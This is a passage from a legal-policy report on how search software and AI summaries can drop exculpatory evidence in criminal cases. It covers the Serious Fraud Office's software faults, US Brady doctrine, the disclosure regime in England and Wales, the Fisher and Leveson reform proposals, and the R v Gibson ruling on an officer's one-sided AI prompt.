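The best-documented loss of favorable evidence in a real case came from ordinary search software. The Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major fraud and bribery in the UK, used a program called Autonomy Introspect to search seized documents. In the office's setup, the program treated certain punctuation marks as part of the word before them, so a search for "bribe" would miss a document in which the word appeared only at the end of a sentence.

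Houssemayne du Boulay, a defense lawyer, represented Richard Morris, a former executive of the security company G4S whom the office accused of fraud. The lawyer recalls that the office admitted in a 2022 letter that it had missed a key document supporting Morris's defense "because of the punctuation." The office dropped the case six months later.

Having a second group search the same documents didn't solve the problem. The office had invited the defense to propose its own search terms but hadn't mentioned the punctuation rule, and Shahid reports in the *Law Gazette* that the defense's searches initially had the same fault.

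The office then had to consider its past convictions. Wagstaff acknowledged in *Initial findings of our e-discovery review* (February 2025) that the fault could have caused the office to miss material it should have disclosed. A year later, Luxton reported in *Update on the Serious Fraud Office's e-discovery review* (2026) that only three of 66 past cases remained to be checked and that the office had found nothing that cast doubt on a conviction.

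How reassuring this is depends on how thoroughly the office searched. Houssemayne du Boulay told Shahid that the office had resisted repeating searches in the reviews he knew about. The office replied that it had corrected the search terms whenever it needed to repeat a search, but this leaves open how often it did so. Coyle (2026), in *UK fraud agency defends cases after evidence doubts linked to software*, mentions reports that one convicted person could use evidence from the review in an appeal.

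In late 2025, the office discovered a second fault. Autonomy had failed to open some files that contain other files, such as zipped folders and email archives. In a prosecution over alleged bribes by the company London Mining, the fault had hidden almost 600,000 items, 19,000 of which needed review for disclosure, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Collapse of major bribery prosecution triggers review of disclosure* (2026). Luxton estimates that the fault may have affected about 20 cases.

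The Serious Fraud Office dropped the London Mining case in February 2026. Its web page *London Mining Plc* (2024, later updated) lists trial delays and problems with witness evidence as reasons, as well as difficulties in obtaining and reviewing material, so the software was at most part of the reason.

Spotlight on Corruption points out that the review of the first fault did not uncover the second, and that official inspectors called the office's disclosure system "robust" in April 2024. A planted-document test might have exposed both faults in an afternoon. The tester would have put the word "bribe" before a period in one document and in another document inside a zipped folder, then searched for it.

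### What a reviewer can notice

Suppose two versions of Reed's file are identical except that only one contains his sister's alibi statement. A tool that leaves the statement out could write the same summary for both, and an officer who has only the summary can't tell which file it came from. If officers flag that summary as incomplete 20% of the time, they will do so whether or not the file contains the statement, so their rate of false alarms will equal their rate of catching the omission.

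Officers can do better than this if they know something that isn't in the summary. One who interviewed the sister may notice that her statement is missing. Calder and colleagues similarly point out that spotting an omission in a witness statement depends partly on the memory of the people who were in the interview. An officer who takes over the case later has no such memory. Experience may still help that officer notice when the summary leaves out something most files contain, such as where Reed claimed to be, but it helps much less with evidence that nobody would expect, such as a gray van outside the shop.

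Opening the file solves the problem but takes time. If a summary has 40 statements with good references, a reviewer can check it for inventions by looking up 40 passages, however long the file is. To check for omissions, the reviewer has to read the file. If the alibi is on one page out of 2,000, a reviewer who reads a random 10% of the pages has a 10% chance of finding it, and would have to read 1,800 pages for a 90% chance.

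Even experts miss many errors in AI drafts. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), a summary of the study, reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited, and 75% of them considered the drafts safe.

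The experiment was a small simulation, and the physicians all worked for one hospital system, as PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* notes. Detectives might do better or worse. But physicians have an advantage in spotting this kind of omission because they learn in training what advice a reply should include, whereas an officer couldn't learn from police training that Reed has a sister.

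Experienced police officers also did poorly in Carnegie Mellon University experiments described in the Federation of American Scientists' memo. When they corrected reports that contained inventions, omissions and events in the wrong order, they missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The memo gives no miss rates and no separate results for omissions. The officers had no training in editing AI text, and they might have taken more care with a real case.

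A flawed report can also distort the memory a reviewer needs to catch its errors. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained misinformation. The misinformation impaired their memory of the incident and influenced how they perceived it, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

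Spearing and colleagues tested two safeguards: actively looking for errors in the report and watching body-camera footage. Their journal abstract calls the safeguards "largely effective," but their conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), mentions only "partial protection."

The experiment tested false information, so it is only indirect evidence about omissions. Checking a report for errors probably does little to reveal a fact it leaves out. Watching the footage might reveal it, because the reviewer goes back to the source.

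### Reviewers without AI

People leave things out too, as Calder and colleagues acknowledge. One Hertfordshire officer said that typing notes when a victim talks fast can mean missing some of what they say. The human reviewers in the opioid litigation rejected about a third of the relevant documents. None of the pilots gave officers and software the same material and counted what each left out, so it's unclear which would miss more.

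The answer may also depend on the officer. In Hertfordshire, writing quality varied more among the human statements than among ADA's, and Walley and Glasspoole-Bird expect such tools to produce fewer very poor and fewer excellent statements. If the same is true of completeness, the tools would make statements more complete where officers are careless or overworked and less complete where they are thorough.

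In the largest cases, nobody could read every document. Shahid reports that the average Serious Fraud Office case grew from about 2 million documents to 6 million between 2010 and 2017, and that the largest live case in January 2025 had about 48 million. At one document a minute, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need 400 years to read them all. In such a case, the realistic alternative to newer software is older software, like the program that missed the document in Morris's case.

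People can also be selective in a way that hurts the accused. In tunnel vision, they settle on a suspect early and then notice mainly the evidence that fits. The Hertfordshire pilot didn't test for this, but some officers' comments show how a tool could make it worse. One officer described steering victims toward the relevant points so that ADA would pick them up. Other interviewees worried that structuring interviews around the software might limit what officers learn.

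Officers also asked for a feature in the second version that would let them select an offense and see which parts of the transcript covered each point to prove. This would help them build a case, but the points to prove are what the prosecution needs, so a fact that suggests innocence might not match any of them.

Editing carries a similar risk. The officer who complained about the new partner had good reason to want a shorter statement, and the partner is probably irrelevant in most cases, but in some he might be a witness or the person who caused the injury. A reviewing officer who has already decided what happened could introduce an omission by deleting him from an accurate draft.

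## What United States law requires when software has filtered the evidence

Prosecutors in Salt Lake County, Utah, use AI to review evidence, and their district attorney says humans remain in control (KSL, *Salt Lake County prosecutors using AI to review evidence*).

Jenia Iontcheva Turner, a law professor, surveyed prosecutors and defense attorneys for *AI Discovery in Criminal Cases*. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Turner on AI Discovery in Criminal Cases* (2026), respondents use AI selectively, for tasks where they think the risk is low or human review can reduce it. However, human review is a weak safeguard against omissions.

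Turner warns that prosecutors can violate a defendant's right to due process if they miss exculpatory evidence because they relied uncritically on AI to look for it. A court's decision would depend partly on whether anyone working for the prosecution knew the evidence existed.

### The Brady rule

Under *Brady v. Maryland*, the prosecution violates due process if it suppresses favorable evidence that is material to guilt or punishment, even if it acts in good faith. Chen, in *Big Data and Brady Disclosures*, a 2024 student note in the *New York University Law Review*, explains that a defendant who wants a new trial has to prove three things:

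- The evidence was favorable.
- The prosecution suppressed it, deliberately or by accident.
- It was material, meaning there is a reasonable probability that disclosure would have changed the result.

Courts consider the effect of all the suppressed evidence together. The statement by Daniel Reed's sister might well be material if the case against him rests on one eyewitness, but probably not if the police also have clear video of him robbing the shop. Courts often reject claims because they consider the withheld evidence too insignificant, according to Garrett and Gershowitz's study *The Brady Materiality Standard* (2026), cited in Kim's *Buried in Plain Sight*.

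*Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) extended the rule to evidence the prosecutor has never seen. The police had inconsistent earlier statements from two eyewitnesses and other evidence that a different man had committed the murder, but didn't tell the prosecutor. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors have a duty to learn of favorable evidence known to others acting for the government in the case, including the police.

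If an officer took the sister's statement, someone on the prosecution team knew about it, so a prosecutor can't excuse a failure to disclose it by pointing to a summary that left it out. In January 2026, a federal judge ruled that prosecutors in the tax case against Tom Goldstein had broken the Brady rule by not handing over an email between their lead case agent and one of Goldstein's accountants (Bloomberg Government, *Tom Goldstein Prosecutors Violated Disclosure Duty, Judge Says*, 2026). No AI was involved, but the same reasoning would apply if software had missed an email that an agent wrote or received.

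The rule is weaker for evidence that doesn't look favorable at first. Chen describes a Seventh Circuit case, *Harris v. Kuba*, in which tests matched bullets from a shooting to bullets from a robbery three weeks later. Another suspect confessed to the robbery, but prosecutors didn't disclose the confession. The court rejected Harris's claim because the confession didn't bear directly on whether he was guilty of the shooting. Under that reasoning, a prosecutor might not have to disclose the report of a gray van outside Reed's shop, even after reading it.

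### A message that nobody has read

Suppose the police also copy the phone of Reed's friend Marcus, whom they suspect of selling the stolen goods. The phone holds 100,000 messages, including one that Reed's sister sent at eleven on the night of the robbery: "Danny's still here, the match has gone to penalties." The software ranks this message near the bottom, and nobody reads it.

The prosecution possesses the message, but nobody on its team knows that it exists. Hartline and colleagues report that courts have not directly decided whether failing to disclose such evidence counts as suppression. They discuss several rulings that point in different directions:

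| Case | What the court decided | What it suggests about the message |
|---|---|---|
| *Kyles* (1995) | Prosecutors must learn of favorable evidence known to the police | Unclear, because nobody knew of it |
| *Skilling* (2009), *Warshak* (2010) | Prosecutors could hand over a huge file without pointing out the favorable documents | Withholding it may be suppression |
| *Salyer* (2010) | In a very large file, meaningful disclosure can require identifying the favorable documents | Prosecutors may have to look for it |
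| *Youngblood* (1988) | Failing to preserve potentially useful evidence violates due process only if the police acted in bad faith | No violation without bad faith |
| *Brooks* (1992) | The harder a search would be, the likelier it must be to find something before prosecutors have to do it | It depends how easy the search is |

*Kyles* leaves the question open because it refers to evidence "known" to someone. Most of the later cases involve information that somebody on the prosecution team knew, or databases held by outside organizations. The law has generally moved in the defendant's favor. The Brady rule at first covered evidence that the defense had requested. The Supreme Court later removed that condition, and then held prosecutors responsible for what the police know.

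The argument from *Skilling* and *Warshak* is indirect. In those cases, prosecutors complied with the rule by handing over the favorable documents, whether or not they had noticed them. Hartline and colleagues infer that prosecutors who withhold such documents risk breaking the rule. They acknowledge that the cases could also mean prosecutors don't have to search every file they hold. Under that reading, Reed would not get the message and would have no claim.

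*Youngblood* seems a poor fit. In that case, the police failed to preserve a victim's clothing properly, and nobody could say what tests on it would have shown. Here, the message still exists, and anyone who reads it can see that it helps Reed. But a court could call an unread document only "potentially" favorable, and Reed would then have to prove bad faith, which is very difficult.

Under *Brooks*, better software could increase what the law requires of prosecutors. Reading all 100,000 messages at one a minute would take about 1,700 hours. If a separate search for alibi evidence could narrow them to 1,000, reading those would take about 17 hours. A prosecutor would then find it much harder to argue that looking was too much trouble. But *Brooks* came before *Kyles*, and Hartline and colleagues think its balancing test still applies only to evidence that nobody knows about.

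### The case for strict liability

Hartline and colleagues want courts to treat any failure to disclose favorable evidence in the prosecution's possession as suppression, even if no one knew about the evidence. They call this strict liability, though it wouldn't make prosecutors personally liable. To overturn a conviction, a defendant would still have to show that the evidence was material.

Hartline and colleagues' main argument is that if liability depends on knowledge, a prosecutor who uses software to find only evidence of guilt is legally safer for not having seen the rest. Strict liability would give the same prosecutor a reason to run a second search for favorable evidence. They also argue that the prosecution is often the only party able to prevent the loss, especially when it has the only copy. Even a very good search will miss some documents, but they would rather the prosecution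 bear the consequences than the accused.

One objection is that this asks too much of prosecutors. In *United States v. Gray* (2011), the Seventh Circuit considered it unreasonable to hold prosecutors responsible for knowing about evidence buried in the databases of institutions that store vast amounts of data. But in that case, an outside contractor held the database. It is harder to sympathize with a prosecutor who holds the data and has already searched it for evidence of guilt.

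A more serious objection is that strict liability may not change much. If nobody has read the message, nobody is likely to discover that the prosecution failed to disclose it. Hartline and colleagues accept that the defense will often be harmed without knowing it. When someone does discover a violation, the usual penalty is a new trial, possibly years later, which may not worry a prosecutor choosing software settings today.

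Prosecutors could also protect themselves by handing over everything unread. The Justice Department's manual already suggests giving the defense access to large collections in case a well-intentioned review misses something. This is better than withholding evidence that helps the defendant, but it leaves the search to defense lawyers, who may have less time and worse software. Police could also respond by seizing less data, which would protect privacy but might leave favorable evidence uncollected.

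The law could instead require a reasonable search. Hartline and colleagues fear that a negligence standard would encourage prosecutors to let software bury evidence, but that depends on what courts consider negligent. If courts treated failing to run a separate search for favorable evidence as negligence, prosecutors would have much the same incentive as under strict liability. Judges would have to assess software settings, though, and Hartline and colleagues reasonably worry that rulings about particular methods would soon be out of date.

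Strict liability fits the existing principle that good faith is no defense. It would probably work best if prosecutors also had to disclose how they searched, since defense lawyers would then have some chance of discovering an inadequate search.

### Data outside the warrant

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, may prevent prosecutors from looking for the message at all. In 2003, U.S. Army investigators copied an accounting firm's hard drives while investigating one of its clients. The drives also held data on many other clients. By the end of 2004, the investigators had separated the files covered by their warrant from the rest. The government still had the remaining files but could not search them without a new warrant.

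Suppose the warrant for Marcus's phone covers only messages about selling stolen goods. Searching his other messages for an alibi for Reed could violate Marcus's Fourth Amendment rights, but leaving them unsearched could violate Reed's right to due process under *Brady*. The conflict is greatest when the data belongs to somebody other than the defendant, because Reed could presumably agree to a search of his own phone.

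Hartline and colleagues describe three ways courts could resolve it:

- The Brady rule doesn't apply to data outside the warrant, because the government doesn't lawfully possess it.
- The rule applies to everything seized. Prosecutors would have to disclose any favorable evidence they found, while courts might exclude any new incriminating evidence.
- Prosecutors must disclose favorable evidence that they come across while sorting the data, but can't run a separate search for more. Hartline and colleagues call this the "encounter rule."

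Under the encounter rule, the software's ranking affects what analysts come across, which is why Hartline and colleagues gave their earlier advice on labeling. They also suggest that a search aimed only at favorable evidence could make courts more willing to apply the rule to everything seized, because prosecutors wouldn't need permission to browse freely. Such a search would still go through Marcus's private messages for someone else's benefit.

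### Withheld, buried or ignored

What the law requires also depends on what the prosecution does with the evidence.

The prosecution suppresses evidence if it withholds the sister's formal statement, because an officer knew about it. Whether withholding the unread phone message is also suppression depends on the unsettled law above. Giving the defense an AI summary of the file wouldn't help in either case if the summary left out the alibi. Kim describes a similar problem with phone evidence, where the defense often receives a report of data selected by an examiner instead of the full copy of the phone, and can't tell what is missing.

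If the prosecution hands over the message among millions of others, most courts that have considered the issue would find no suppression. The prosecution must not pad the file to hide favorable evidence, and the defense must be able to search the file. Some federal trial judges have required more. In *United States v. Hsia* (1998), a judge held that the government couldn't hand over 600,000 documents and leave the defense to find favorable evidence that the government already knew about. Another judge applied the same principle to about 3.5 million pages in *United States v. Saffarinia* (2020).

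As Kim points out, these rulings cover only evidence that the government knows is favorable. This gives prosecutors a reason to read less, because a prosecutor who has read the sister's message may have to point it out, while one who let software skip it does not.

Courts that allow bulk handovers have relied partly on the idea that the defense can search the file as well as the prosecution can. Hartline and colleagues suggest that courts might put more of the burden on prosecutors whose software is much better than the defense's. In *Salyer*, where the judge took the minority view, the defense team was small.

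Lawyers also don't always open the files they have access to. Texas defense attorneys interviewed for *Neglected Discovery* (Turner et al., 2024) blamed unread evidence on its volume, high caseloads, low pay, poor technical skills and clients who wanted a quick resolution, among other things. If Reed's lawyer never looks for the message, Reed may be able to claim ineffective assistance of counsel, but he probably has no Brady claim.

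Chen argues that trial judges could do more without waiting for Congress or the Supreme Court. They could use their existing powers over the exchange of evidence to make prosecutors take reasonable steps to find and identify favorable material. In Reed's case, a judge could order a separate search for messages about where he was that night.

The law protects Reed least when the prosecution discloses the whole file but decides to charge him, or offers him a plea deal, after reading only a summary that omits the alibi. The Brady rule governs what the defense receives, so once the defense has the message, the prosecution has not suppressed it, even if the prosecutor never read it and would have dropped the case after doing so.

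Defendants may also agree to a plea deal before the defense receives the case file. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution doesn't require prosecutors to disclose impeachment evidence before a guilty plea. The Court did not decide whether they must disclose exculpatory evidence by then, and federal appeals courts disagree on that question. Most American convictions come from guilty pleas, so this is a large gap in the disclosure rules.

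Prosecutors have good reason to want summaries at this stage. Kim reports that prosecutors in Jefferson County, Colorado, estimate that an attorney with about 100 felony cases can be responsible for reviewing some 400 hours of video. Colorado law requires prosecutors to disclose certain evidence within 21 days of an early court appearance.

### Summaries, prompts and search logs

A defense lawyer who suspects that software missed evidence would want to see the prosecution's prompts and the software's logs. A prompt such as "list the evidence that Reed committed the robbery" would show that nobody had asked about his innocence, and a log could show that the software ranked his sister's message 96,000th and that nobody opened it.

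The Brady rule doesn't give the defense a general right to these records. The records themselves would have to be favorable and material, and a log of a careless search doesn't prove that the search missed anything. Hartline and colleagues suggest that prosecutors should still disclose how they used search software, including whether they ran a separate search for favorable evidence and how they labeled it.

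Cases on facial recognition offer some support. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to disclose 13 kinds of information about a search that had helped lead police to the defendant, including its error rates and the other possible matches. The court reasoned that nobody could tell whether this material was exculpatory without having it. According to Kim, the state's highest court largely endorsed this approach in *State v. Miles* (2026), but rejected a fixed checklist and considered it too early to order disclosure of the source code.

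In *Johnson v. State* (2025), a Maryland appeals court reversed a robbery conviction because the state had disclosed its use of facial recognition only eight days before trial. EDRM's *Criminal Conviction Reversed After State Failed to Timely & Fully Disclose* quotes the court's finding that Johnson still didn't know what software the police had used or which other suspects it had suggested.

The same reasoning could apply to a list of low-ranked documents, since nobody can tell without looking whether it includes favorable evidence. But these cases involved software that pointed police to a suspect, so the defense had an obvious need to test it. New Jersey's rulings also rest partly on the state's own rules for exchanging evidence. A court might see document review as an internal task and require much less disclosure.

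Prosecutors could also invoke work-product protection, which lets lawyers withhold much of what they prepare for a case, especially their opinions and strategy. Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 16 similarly excludes most internal government reports and memos from ordinary disclosure. A prompt asking for weaknesses in Reed's alibi would reveal a prosecutor's thinking, and so might the resulting summary. A vendor's standard prompt or an automatic log of opened documents would reveal much less, so the case for protecting either is weaker.

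Work-product protection covers a lawyer's document rather than the underlying facts, so a prosecutor can't withhold the sister's statement just because an internal summary mentions it. No published criminal ruling seems to have decided how the protection applies to a prosecutor's prompts or AI summaries.

A recent civil ruling favors secrecy. *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided by a federal court in California in June 2026, concerned Relativity's aiR, the language model tool described earlier. Robey-Phillips and Solinger (2026) report in *Generative AI Does Not Eliminate Discovery Burden* that the court treated aiR as a form of technology-assisted review and let LinkedIn narrow the documents by keyword before using the tool.

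LinkedIn only had to disclose that it had not trained the tool on examples, that the tool made the final decisions about relevance, and that people checked samples of the results. It did not have to provide the error rate, the number of people checking, or an estimate of how many relevant documents the tool had rejected.

Prosecutors may cite *Schulte* to resist similar requests, but it is a weak guide here because it was a civil case, and LinkedIn had no constitutional duty to find evidence that helped the other side. Robey-Phillips and Solinger, whose law firm advises companies under investigation, also say that prosecutors often demand details of how those companies use review software. Prosecutors would find it awkward to argue that the same details about their own searches don't matter.

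### The first rulings and state laws

No published criminal ruling appears to have decided whether the prosecution suppresses evidence when AI filters it out. The closest recent rulings concern text that AI wrote.

An Arizona state trooper arrested a man for drunk driving in October 2026 and ended the written statement with a notice that a tool called Truleo AI had helped generate it. A court commissioner released the man because he couldn't tell whether AI had written the factual allegations, and so couldn't decide whether there was probable cause (Henderson, 2026, *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*). The order did not dismiss the charges. After the commissioner raised the same concern in a domestic violence case, Maricopa County prosecutors circulated proposed wording for notices of AI use (The Phoenix Focal, 2026, *Maricopa County Attorney's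 Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance*).

Johnson (2026) reports in *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* that a California appeals court decided to appoint a judge to investigate AI-related errors by prosecutors in four criminal cases. Invented or altered content is easier to bring before a judge than an omission because it is visible in the text.

California also regulates police reports written with AI. Under *Penal Code section 13663*, a report must name the program, state that AI wrote all or part of it, and include the signature of the officer who prepared it. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report. According to a California Senate press release, the agency must also identify who created the report and any video or audio it relied on.

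These records could help a defense lawyer trace an omission. If the first draft mentions the sister's alibi and the final report doesn't, someone removed it. If neither mentions it, the lawyer still knows which recordings to check. But the law covers official reports, so it probably doesn't require police to keep an AI summary that a detective uses to review a case file.

The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) may reach further in that respect. It applies to police reports and any "other law enforcement record" created wholly or partly with generative AI, which could include a written summary of a file. The record must include a disclaimer, and its author must certify that it is accurate, but an officer could truthfully certify a summary that omits the alibi.

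## What the law requires in England and Wales and elsewhere in Europe

The Brady rule covers evidence that the prosecution already has. In England and Wales, the police must also look for evidence that could help the suspect. Parliament set up the present system in the *Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996*, after disclosure failures had contributed to several miscarriages of justice. The Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026) describes how it works:

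1. Investigators pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry, including those that point away from the suspect.
2. They record and keep anything that may have a bearing on the case, unless it couldn't possibly affect it.
3. A disclosure officer examines this material and lists the "unused" part on schedules. Unused material is relevant but not part of the prosecution's evidence. The defense normally receives the schedule of non-sensitive items but not the sensitive one.
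4. The disclosure officer draws the prosecutor's attention to any item that might meet the legal test for disclosure.
5. The prosecutor decides which items to inspect and gives the defense those that meet the test.
6. The defense sets out the issues in dispute, often in a written defense statement, and the prosecutor keeps disclosure under review as the case develops.

An item meets the test if it might reasonably be considered capable of undermining the case against the accused or helping the defense. This is a much lower bar than materiality in American law. The statement by Daniel Reed's sister that he was at her flat until midnight would meet the test even if the police had clear video of him robbing the shop.

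The Act originally required prosecutors to disclose material that "in the prosecutor's opinion" might undermine their case. Parliament later replaced this with an objective test, so a prosecutor can no longer withhold evidence of an alibi just because they sincerely believe the alibi is worthless.

But the test depends on the earlier steps, because the Act applies it only to material that the prosecutor possesses or has inspected, and most unused material stays with the police. The prosecutor will see the message that Reed's sister sent to his friend Marcus ("Danny's still here, the match has gone to penalties") only if the disclosure officer points it out or describes it well enough that the prosecutor asks to see it.

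### What a schedule entry can hide

A disclosure officer could describe the sister's formal statement in any of these ways:

- "Statement of suspect's sister."
- "Statement of suspect's sister about an evening watching football."
- "Statement of suspect's sister, who says he was at her flat until midnight."

All three entries are true, but only the last mentions the alibi. The second may be worse than the first, although it contains more information. A prosecutor who sees a bare label knows that it says almost nothing about the statement, and might open the statement to find out what the sister said. The longer entry seems to cover that already, so the prosecutor has less reason to look. A language model that writes fluent descriptions could produce many entries like the second.

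The defense reads the same entry, so a poor description can mislead both sides. A defendant who has served a defense statement can ask a judge to order disclosure, but needs reasonable cause to believe that the prosecution holds something it should have disclosed. Reed knows where he was that night and can tell his lawyer to look for his sister's statement. He does not know that a stranger saw a gray van outside the shop, so he cannot tell his lawyer to look for evidence of it.

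People also write bad schedule entries, and the Home Office acknowledges that quality varies between agencies and police forces. A good AI tool might well describe more alibis than a tired officer would, but nobody seems to have published a comparison.

Digital material makes the problem harder because an officer may cover all 100,000 messages on Marcus's phone with a single entry, a practice called block listing. The officer must still list separately any message that might meet the disclosure test, but can do so only if a person or software has identified it.

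A "metadata schedule" might help. It lists items by details the phone records automatically, such as sender, date and time. It wouldn't mention penalties or football, but it would show that Reed's sister sent Marcus a message at eleven on the night of the robbery. Reed's lawyer might then ask to read it. The schedule doesn't depend on a model's assessment of importance, but it would help little if the relevant message came from an unknown number.

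The current *Attorney General's Guidelines on Disclosure* (2022, updated 2024) took effect on May 29, 2024, and explain how to apply the Act. The law firm Olliers, in *Revised Attorney General's Guidelines on Disclosure 2024*, identifies the added detail on digital material as the main change. The Attorney General's supplementary guidelines of 2011 had already accepted keyword searches and sampling where there was too much digital material to read. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Disclosure Manual* tells prosecutors to discuss the digital strategy with investigators early, which would be a good time to ask whether anyone plans to search for evidence of innocence.

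The Guidelines also list kinds of material that prosecutors should presume meet the test unless there is a reason to think otherwise, including records of emergency calls, earlier accounts by witnesses and records of interviews with potential witnesses. This safeguard suits AI tools rather well because an officer can check whether the schedule includes every witness interview without first deciding which ones matter. The sister's statement would be on the list because of the kind of document it is, even if a model rated it unimportant.

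### Drafts and prompts as unused material

Calder and colleagues argue that if an AI tool invents a detail in a witness statement and an officer removes it, the faulty draft belongs on the schedule of unused material. The defense could use that draft to suggest that the witness first gave a different account, even if the witness never did.

A draft that leaves something out can matter too. Suppose the first draft of the shopkeeper's statement omits "it was dark and I only saw him from behind," and an officer restores it after checking the recording. The draft shows that the tool dropped a qualifier that helps Reed, and his lawyer might reasonably ask what it dropped from the other statements. If nobody notices the omission, the recording will be the only evidence of it.

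Calder and colleagues report no consensus on whether police must record, keep and schedule these intermediate outputs. The same question applies to prompts. Without a record of them, a court may wonder whether a generated statement gives the witness's version of events or the officer's. But each extra version that police keep gives the disclosure officer and the prosecutor more to review, and a long series of drafts can itself make it look as if the police influenced the witness.

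### The Fisher and Leveson reviews

Two official reviews have proposed a larger role for AI. Jonathan Fisher, a senior barrister, published 45 recommendations on disclosure in March 2025. Sir Brian Leveson, a retired judge, made ten more in February 2026 as part of a wider review of the criminal courts. The government replied to both in July 2026. These are the proposals that most affect omissions:

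| Proposal | From | Government's response |
|---|---|---|
| State that nobody has to review every item manually | Fisher | Agreed |
| Use technology, including AI summaries, to write schedules | Both | Agreed with changes, starting with pilots |
| Allow metadata schedules | Fisher | Agreed |
| Tell the defense what technology the prosecution used and how it checked the tools | Fisher | Agreed in principle |
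| Have an officer certify that the technology was set up correctly | Fisher | Preferred checks by the organization as a whole |
| Give defendants back their own data instead of searching it for them | Fisher | Refused in its current form |
| Let the defense propose search terms and see the results | Leveson | Agreed in principle, with details undecided |
| Abolish the list of material presumed to meet the test | Leveson | Refused for now, while pilots continue |
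| Use AI to summarize the first case papers for court staff | Leveson | Agreed, with a related pilot under way |

The first proposal would let technology assist at three points: finding relevant material, finding material that may meet the disclosure test, and helping the prosecutor review what remains. Losses could add up across these points, as they do in summaries of summaries. If software did most of the sorting and kept 90% of the favorable items at each point, independently of the other points, about 73% would get through all three.

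The government says technology should assist professional judgment rather than replace it, but an officer can judge only the items the software selects. Fisher would let the defense object to the method if it does so early and links the objection to its defense statement, which it can do only if it knows what the method was.

Under Fisher's plan, prosecutors would describe their technology in a Disclosure Management Document, which sets out how they will handle disclosure in a case. The most complex cases could enter an "Intensive Disclosure Regime," in which the court would receive full details of how the software was configured and a judge could order more. The government has promised only to explore a pilot of this regime.

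It also resisted making individual officers certify the technology. That is reasonable up to a point, because an ordinary disclosure officer couldn't have been expected to discover the punctuation fault in the Serious Fraud Office's search software. An organization can test for such faults once and correct them everywhere. But a general check can't show that somebody in Reed's case asked the tool only for evidence of guilt, so the defense needs the prompt used in his case.

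The government plans a protocol that sets expectations for all the agencies involved on testing AI tools and keeping records. It mentions accuracy, security, explainability and bias, but not completeness.

More encouragingly, the government refused to abolish the list of presumed categories. The police complain that the list makes them redact a lot of material, and early results from a pilot in Merseyside and Cheshire suggest that a simpler approach saves time. But the government feared that without the list, people could overlook disclosable material. That risk would presumably be greater if AI summaries replaced the list.

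Returning data to defendants would have resembled the bulk handovers that most American courts accept. The prosecution would no longer have had to search the returned material, though it would still have had to reveal any favorable evidence it became aware of. The government objected mainly that police would have to copy whole devices, although the law requires them to extract only what they need. The plan wouldn't have helped with Marcus's phone, because it covered only data the defendant had previously had access to.

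Another proposal, from Fisher, is that police should not have to write a full schedule before a charging decision if the suspect has indicated that he will probably plead guilty to a serious charge. The government supports the idea and says police would write a full schedule if the defendant changed his mind. But Reed might decide to plead guilty because the police summary makes the case look hopeless, and without a schedule his lawyer would be less likely to notice what the summary left out.

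Leveson's plan for court staff carries a similar risk. An AI tool would use standard questions to summarize the initial details of the prosecution case. These papers often include a police summary, so the result could be a summary of a summary. A question such as "What does the defendant say happened?" would help, but only if the answer was still in the papers.

Lawyers have been wary. Zoe Osborne, a partner at the law firm Steptoe, told Law360 that users need to be trained and to properly understand AI's limits, and that the defense and prosecution need to discuss its use with "full transparency." She added that a lot could go wrong. The government's commitments partly address these concerns, but most still depend on pilots, new rules or decisions by judges.

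The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* announced that PoliceAI would pilot tools that summarize digital material, with the aim of using them in all forces in 2027. That leaves little time to find out what the summaries omit. The government that made these plans has since left office, so its successor may change them.

### *R v Gibson* and the pause on some AI tools

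In *R v Gibson* (September 2026), the Court of Appeal considered a case in which a police officer had deliberately asked AI for a one-sided document. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes the case. Jerome Gibson had pleaded guilty to inflicting serious injury, threatening someone with a blade and damaging property, and received 44 months in prison. Before sentencing, the officer uploaded the victim's interview to Microsoft Copilot and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible." The officer quoted the sentencing guideline, asked for the statement to meet its higher category of harm, and said the goal was the highest sentence.

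The Court called this "deplorable" and said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. Gibson's appeal on this point still failed because the Court was satisfied that the statement had not increased his sentence. The sentencing judge had recognized the problem with the statement and relied on only a few facts that the victim had actually described, such as Gibson's balaclava and her fear that he meant to kill her.

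The tool in this case selected and presented material as the officer had instructed. In a silent omission, an officer might ask neutrally for a summary of the Reed file and receive one without the alibi. The differences affect how anyone could discover the problem:

| | Instructed selection | Silent omission |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Asks for one side | May look perfectly fair |
| Text | May sound like advocacy | May sound neutral |
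| Officer | Knows the document is one-sided | May have no idea |
| Best evidence of the fault | The prompt | The source documents |

Keeping prompts would therefore expose cases like *Gibson* much more reliably than it would expose silent omissions. The judge in *Gibson* could also recognize the rhetoric on the page, whereas a short, calm summary that left out the sister's statement might seem unusually objective.

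Some prompts fall between the two. An officer who asks a tool to list the evidence for each element of robbery has told it to select incriminating evidence, but may have done so only because a charging report needs it. Such a prompt is probably much more common than a request to make a judge weep, and it could still lead the tool to leave out an alibi, but the Court's criticism doesn't clearly extend to it.

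Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) reports that a Derbyshire detective was under criminal investigation in August 2026 for allegedly telling a chatbot to write case paperwork in ways meant to influence charging decisions. Several rape convictions were under review. Nobody had brought charges at that point, and the allegations may be wrong.

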